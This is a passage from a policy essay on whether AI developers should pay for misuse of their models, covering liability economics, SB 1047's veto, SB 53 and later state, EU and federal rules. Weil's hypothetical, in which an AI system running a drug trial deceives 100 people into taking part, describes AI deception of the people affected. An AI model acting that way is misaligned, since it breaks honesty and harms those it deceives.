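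Supporters of SB 1047 sometimes overlooked the missing benefits too. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* claimed that liability would stop a developer from releasing a model only if the developer itself thought the risk of catastrophe was too high. But a developer might also hold back because it expected to earn little from a model that would help many people, or because it feared a jury would decide the case wrongly.

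### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

One way to choose between these positions is to put the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, a principle the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in 1970. If one party could prevent an accident for $1,000 and another for $1 million, this gives the first a reason to act and spares the second the expense. The principle does not require anyone to prevent harm at any price. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, defines a precaution as justified if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

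A criminal can always avoid the harm simply by not committing the crime. The law should punish him, but the threat of a lawsuit will not deter someone who expects to die in the attack or who has no money. It therefore makes sense to ask who else could have stopped him. A hammer manufacturer such as Stanley could have prevented a hammer attack only by making worse hammers for everyone. A motor manufacturer is in much the same position, unless it knows what a customer is building.

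For AI, the answer varies with the kind of misuse. An email provider can block a malicious link more cheaply than a developer can train a model to recognise an innocent-looking phishing email. But if a hosted model can guide someone through an attack on a power grid, the developer may be able to block the requests for much less than every utility would have to spend on stronger defences. Often the developer and the utility should both act, since the utility still has to install security updates. The academics' letter relied on the same principle, that the duty belongs with whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The principle is sound, but it will sometimes support Ng's view that the duty belongs with the application.

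### When one product can do enormous harm

A million hammers can do a lot of damage only if many people decide to attack someone, whereas one model can answer millions of people at once. If someone posts a way around its safeguards online, all of them can try it the same afternoon. Copying an open-weight model also costs almost nothing, while a motor factory needs more copper and steel for every motor. The risk of so much harm at once makes models harder to insure. An insurer can estimate how many people will hurt themselves with hammers next year because the accidents are mostly unrelated, but a weakness in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at the same time.

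Very few companies train the largest models, and Marcus pointed out that every company facing the bill's stronger rules was worth billions of dollars. Government staff could read a dozen safety protocols, though they could not inspect every workshop capable of making a hammer. Having so few companies to oversee makes regulation easier, but it does not show that the models are dangerous.

The most important difference is that the harm might be more than any developer could pay for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and companies whose assets are smaller than the damage they might cause. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount.

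Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The developer could spend $200 million on a precaution that would halve the chance.

| | For society | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss at a 0.1 percent chance | $500 million | $50 million |
| Expected saving from halving the chance | $250 million | $25 million |
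| Cost of the precaution | $200 million | $200 million |
| Saving minus cost | $50 million gain | $175 million loss |

The precaution is worth buying, but a developer that cared only about money would not buy it, even if it were certain to lose in court after a catastrophe. The developer's expected saving is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its own loss, and it can lose only a tenth of what society would. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $400 billion at stake.

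Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in such cases. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, one with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage and the other with a 1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the company, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, in which case the company would owe nothing.

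This argument helps in the case of the $50 billion developer but does not solve the problem. If taking the precaution guaranteed that the developer would win in court, it would remove the whole $50 million expected loss instead of half of it, but that is still only a quarter of what the precaution costs.

### Duties before the harm

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that damages cannot give a company enough reason to prevent harm greater than its own value, and that safety rules are the obvious remedy. This limit on damages is the main economic reason to impose duties before anything goes wrong. If a court can stop a release until the developer takes a precaution, even a developer with few assets has to take it.

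SB 1047 used both methods, requiring tests and safeguards in advance and allowing the state to sue for damages afterwards. Its fines would not have closed the gap in the example, since even for a model that cost $150 million to train, the fine for a first violation would have been at most $15 million. The state's power to seek an injunction would have mattered more than the fines.

Damages would still be useful for the many harms that a developer can afford to pay for, and for dangers that regulators fail to notice. But Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little left to lose.

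Weil thinks liability can work for catastrophes if courts punish developers for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money to do so.

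The extra award is 200 times the victim's actual loss, and Weil acknowledges that courts dislike such high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. He also admits that his plan fails if no smaller accident precedes a catastrophe. Separately, he would require developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models, so that victims could recover more than the developer owned. A developer that could find neither an insurer nor investors willing to put up enough money instead could not release its model. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful only when insurers can see how careful they are. An AI insurer would therefore have to examine the developer's tests and safeguards, much as a regulator would.

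Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a proposal that the leading developers share any liability that one of them could not pay. It follows the American system in which other insurers help pay the customers of an insurer that fails. Ten developers worth $50 billion each could in theory cover the $500 billion catastrophe, but it would take everything they owned.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes almost the opposite bargain. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. The threat of such lawsuits is already too weak an incentive to prevent a $500 billion catastrophe. But a large developer could easily pay for a $5 million theft, so in that case the protection would remove a real incentive, and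 the certifiers' standards would have to be good enough to replace it.

### How much depends on the numbers?

The $500 billion example assumes that the developer cares only about its expected losses in court, has no insurance and would certainly have to pay. It also assumes that someone knows the probability and has found a precaution that works. Real executives may care about other people's lives, their own reputations and their shares in the company, which would make them more careful. But victims might be unable to prove which model the attacker used, and that would make the developer's expected loss even smaller.

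The result is also sensitive to the probability. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.07 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the precaution would save society only $175 million, less than its $200 million cost. Nobody can estimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Ng had reason to object in TIME to laws based on "AI's hypothetical harms", at least when they require expensive precautions against dangers that nobody has measured.

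In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, cited by Oxford Law Blogs, the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent. These are informed opinions about something that has never happened, and a court cannot use them to determine how likely a particular model is to cause a particular disaster. Weil replies that any programme to reduce the risks of AI, whether through regulation, subsidies or charity, relies on some estimate of how large they are. That is true, but it is a better argument for cheap precautions, such as testing, than for one that costs $200 million.

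A developer worth $50 billion can pay at most a tenth of a $500 billion loss, whether the chance of that loss is 0.1 percent or one in a million. Critics can reasonably dispute how much the developer should spend on safety, but if such a loss is possible at all, the threat of damages will lead it to spend too little.

Another objection is that motors and computers also spread everywhere, and their makers never needed special rules about misuse. Computers are the better example, since people can copy software as easily as a model and one virus can infect millions of machines. Their history shows that a society can benefit enormously from a technology whose makers rarely pay for its misuse, but not that a rule like SB 1047's would have done much damage. No crime someone could commit with a 1984 Macintosh was likely to cause $500 million of harm, so Apple would have had little to fear from a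 law limited to crimes that harmful. Also, nobody knows how much safer software would be today if its makers had paid for more of the damage.

### Smaller and open-source developers

Ng argued in TIME that companies would need "armies of lawyers" to comply with SB 1047, and that the burden would fall especially on free, open-source software. The bill's dollar thresholds exempted most small developers, and Marcus thought anyone who could spend $100 million on training could afford some paperwork and a few tests. He was probably right about the cost of complying, but that doesn't show that these developers could afford to be sued after a disaster.

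The argument about uncollected benefits is strongest for open-weight models. A company that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from the hospitals, students and rival companies that use it, but it could still have to pay for harm a criminal does with it. Under strict liability, its safest choice would often be to withhold the model, even if publishing it would do far more good than harm. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect. Shavell found that financial requirements can keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

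Open release can also make it easier to escape liability. Ramakrishnan points out that a hosted model leaves records of how people used it, whereas the victims of an attack with an open-weight model may struggle to prove which model was involved. A developer might choose the riskier kind of release because victims would find it harder to sue. A negligence rule reduces this incentive, since a court could decide that publishing the weights was itself careless. A duty to test before release can also be enforced without tracing an attack to a particular model.

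### Is the size of a model a good measure of its danger?

SB 1047 used the computing power and cost of training to decide which models to cover. Both are easy to measure, and a developer can work them out before training starts. But Weil, who supported the bill, wrote that the risks "may be only weakly correlated with model training costs" and criticised the bill for basing its fines on those costs. Newsom later made a similar complaint about size when he vetoed the bill.

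Cheaper models had begun to catch up within months of the veto. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on the mathematics and programming tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but even ten times that amount would have been well below $100 million.

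The delay may also be short for dangerous abilities. In April 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that other companies would soon match the hacking skills of Anthropic's newest model, and that open-source models from China would do so within a year and a half. If he was right, a law that covered only expensive models would apply to the first developers to reach a dangerous ability but not to many of those that followed.

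The early version of SB 1047 partly dealt with this by also covering cheaper models that were likely to perform as well as the largest ones. Weil considered this provision an important safeguard against more efficient training methods. But it would have made it harder for a start-up to know whether the law applied to its model, and legislators replaced it with the cost threshold. This made the bill's scope clearer for small developers, but it no longer covered cheap models that were highly capable.

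A law could use size to decide who must run a few inexpensive tests, then impose stricter duties only on developers whose models turn out to be dangerous. That would avoid treating every large model as a threat. But it would miss a dangerous model that cost $6 million to train, unless the law also required testing when a smaller developer had good reason to think its model could match one already known to be dangerous.

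## Did lawmakers accept the comparison?

Newsom's complaint about size was one of two main objections in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). His other objection, that the bill ignored where people would use an AI system, is much closer to Ng's argument about the electric motor. Newsom did not mention motors, hammers or developers' liability, although the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes liability among the first features of the bill.

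### What Newsom objected to

Newsom thought a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. This objection has almost nothing in common with the tool argument. If a small model can be more dangerous than a large one, some of the danger must come from the model, which Ng had denied in June. Taken at face value, Newsom's objection is a reason to regulate more models, or to find out what models can do before deciding which ones to regulate. He also said the bill might curtail innovation, a milder version of Ng's warning that liable manufacturers would stop making useful motors.

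On deployment, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". A hospital's program for recommending drug doses and a website that suggests names for cats might run on the same model, and the bill would have given the model's developer the same duties in either case. Ng made the same point with his blender example. Newsom objected that the bill ignored context, but he did not claim that only context mattered, so his position was closer to Ng's cautious August article than to the June letter. His objection has the same gap as Ng's proposal, because rules for hospitals and banks would not affect a criminal who attacks a power grid.

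Newsom then agreed with Senator Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and "severe consequences for bad actors", and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not say whether "bad actors" meant criminals, careless developers or both. He had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, but he did not suggest that these made rules for developers unnecessary. He wanted those rules to be based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing.

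In his veto message, Newsom adopted part of one premise of the tool argument, that safety depends on the application, and hinted at another, that regulation will deprive the public of useful products. He didn't adopt either of the critics' conclusions. He did not write that the law should leave models unregulated, and he gave no opinion on whether developers should pay when someone else misuses their models.

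### Ng's victory letter

Ng celebrated the veto a few days later in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He repeated that SB 1047 had made the "fundamental mistake" of regulating technology rather than applications, and added that the bill was confusing and would have raised costs without making anyone safer. He quoted the veto message only on evidence. He omitted the passage that best supported his argument, on deployment, and the least favorable one, in which Newsom refused to wait for a catastrophe.

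Like Newsom, Ng contrasted the bill with the federal government's more evidence-based work. The US AI Safety Institute, which did much of that work, had agreed in August 2024 to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Those tests would have been pointless if safety were purely a property of applications. Ng also wanted more research on AI's risks and more transparency about models, and he expected red teaming to help. California's next law also focused on transparency.

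### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help California work out how to regulate advanced AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047 and whom Ng thanked in his letter. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 and a final version in June.

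The group took no position on particular bills. It recommended that developers disclose more about their models and safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harmful incidents. Its main recommendations did not include a new liability rule. According to the final report, evidence that models could help novices make biological and other weapons had grown since the March draft. This conclusion was about models, and the group's best-known member had argued that SB 1047 would punish developers for uses they could not predict.

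Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. After the final report, he expanded it to include duties for developers of the largest models, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically about the safety of frontier AI, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

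SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what they will do if so, and how they protect the weights from theft. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

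Even the smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish some information about each model, including its intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

These duties do not fit the claim that safety is a property of applications, because large developers must publish their assessments by the day of release. Developers are also expected to consider misuse, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

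However, SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care or forbid them to release an unreasonably dangerous model. The Attorney General cannot use it to claim damages for a catastrophe that a model enabled. Only large developers face fines, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The fines apply when a developer fails to publish or report required information, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework. A developer can change its framework if it publishes any important change and its reasons within 30 days.

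The effect is clearest in the power grid example, where a criminal used a model to do $600 million in damage. That loss is below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Even if the damage had been $2 billion, SB 53 would count the cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack that the criminal directed step by step would not count, although SB 1047 would have covered it if the model had given him precise instructions. If he had told an agent to black out the region, the attack could have counted, and the developer would have had to report it. A large developer that had broken its own framework could have owed up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, its fine for a first violation could have reached $15 million, plus damages.

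The utility could still sue for negligence because SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law. The legislature also found that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A lawyer could quote that finding, along with the developer's published risk assessments, although the finding does not create an enforceable duty.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards in the vetoed bill mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. On that view, SB 53 preserved most of SB 1047. But the two bills differ greatly when a policy is inadequate. SB 1047 would have let a court find a company careless even if it had faithfully followed its policy, whereas SB 53 mainly punishes companies for not doing what they said they would.

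The new law did little to meet the two objections in the veto message. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although the legislature acknowledged that smaller models might become dangerous. A state department must review the definitions every year from 2027. A developer's duties still don't depend on whether customers use the model in hospitals or for trivial tasks. The most important change was the removal of liability for enabling critical harm, which Newsom had not mentioned. That change may have made the bill easier to sign, as may the working group's support for transparency and another year of evidence.

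### How other laws answer the question

New York moved in the same direction. In June 2025, legislators passed a Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that, much like SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and a 2026 amendment replaced the text with one close to SB 53. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about due care almost word for word.

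Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk in basically the same way as California's law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

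California's SB 813 was originally meant to reduce developers' liability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), private organisations would have certified models and applications, and certified developers would have had a complete defence to most lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Dean Ball's plan for private governance offered developers a similar bargain. The committee objected that immunity makes people less careful and forces victims to bear losses that others caused. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's trial lawyers both opposed the bill.

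Legislators removed the immunity before Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving expert auditors, but nobody has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that met the state's standards will be relevant evidence but will not decide the case. Failing to meet one of those standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

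The European Union's AI Act regulates both applications and models. It has stricter rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and medical care, which is roughly what Ng and Newsom wanted. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built their models and to give information to companies that build on them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine developers that break these rules, but the Act does not give victims of misuse a right to compensation.

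| Law | Position in December 2026 | Does it regulate the model or the use? | Does it make the developer pay for misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The model | No, but large developers can be fined for breaking their own duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enforcement begins in January 2027 | The model | No, but developers can be fined for breaking their own duties |
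| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The model | Its main duties are to disclose, report and undergo audits |
| California's SB 813 | The agency has until January 2028 to set criteria | Both, through voluntary audits | It creates neither new liability nor immunity |
| EU AI Act | Duties for models have applied since August 2025 | Both | No, but developers can be fined for breaking their own duties |

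Compensation in Europe depends on other laws. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability, but a revised directive on defective products, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. Under it, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage. If a developer's weak safeguards counted as a defect, the developer might therefore have to compensate an injured person even if a criminal had exploited the weakness.

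The lawmakers behind SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the EU's rules for models rejected the tool argument's broader conclusion that the law should regulate only applications and the people who misuse models. They also declined to create special liability for enabling someone else's crime. But the texts don't show that these lawmakers thought developers should never pay for misuse. California left ordinary negligence claims intact, removed the immunity provision from SB 813 and, in AB 316, stopped defendants from blaming the AI. Whether a careless developer must pay for misuse is still mostly a question for the courts.

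### "Regulate use, not development"

The tool argument has had more success as a slogan in Washington. In January 2025, Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, published *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The firm's 2024 letter against SB 1047 had not mentioned hammers, but Perault wrote that if someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers do not create "a separate legal regime to dictate how hammers are made". He made the same argument about computers and the technical protocols behind email and websites.

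Perault used the hammer analogy to make a narrower claim than Hildenbrand's. He opposed special rules for building models, which he thought would hurt start-ups, but he accepted that developers who broke existing law should be held accountable. He wanted governments to spend more on enforcing laws against fraud and discrimination, and to train prosecutors to handle cases involving AI. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that a careless developer should pay damages under ordinary negligence law.

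The firm, also known as a16z, gave the federal government similar advice for its national AI action plan. In a16z's September 2025 podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and a colleague discussed how people had misinterpreted the slogan.

Attempts in Congress to block state AI laws at first made no distinction between the use of AI and its development. Senator Ted Cruz proposed withholding federal money from states that enforced AI laws during the next ten years, as Butler (2025) recounts in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Many of those laws dealt with uses of AI, such as deepfakes. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn but dropped the idea, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

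President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of the laws the department challenged was Colorado's, which covered uses of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. A supporter of Perault's slogan should have preferred that kind of law. Colorado replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

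The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) came closer to the tool argument than any of the laws in the table. It advised Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, and from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The second recommendation is almost exactly Hildenbrand's point about Stanley and the hammer. The White House also wanted existing agencies to oversee AI in their own industries, much as Ng had proposed.

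But the framework would have let states enforce general laws against developers as well as users. The White House did not say whether this included a negligence claim against a developer whose model a criminal had misused. The framework also recommended that national security agencies study the most advanced models' capabilities and plan for their dangers, so it did not treat safety as purely a matter of applications. It was only advice to Congress, but the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, hoped to turn it into legislation.

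The most serious attempt so far came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who released a draft bill in June 2026. It would have blocked state laws "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years but left states free to regulate the use of AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The draft followed the slogan only in limiting the states, because the federal government would have regulated development instead. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

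Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

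Federal pressure has affected some states without a new statute. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* links that pressure to frontier-model bills that stalled or changed in Nebraska, Florida and Utah. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who withdrew the Utah bill, plans to reintroduce it. At the same event on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state rules could drive smaller companies out of some states.

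In early December 2026, Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive AI law, and California, New York and Illinois still had their own AI laws. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November and would take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than its own rules, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Both had already proposed duties for the companies that train the models, so their disagreement was about how far states may go beyond the federal rules.
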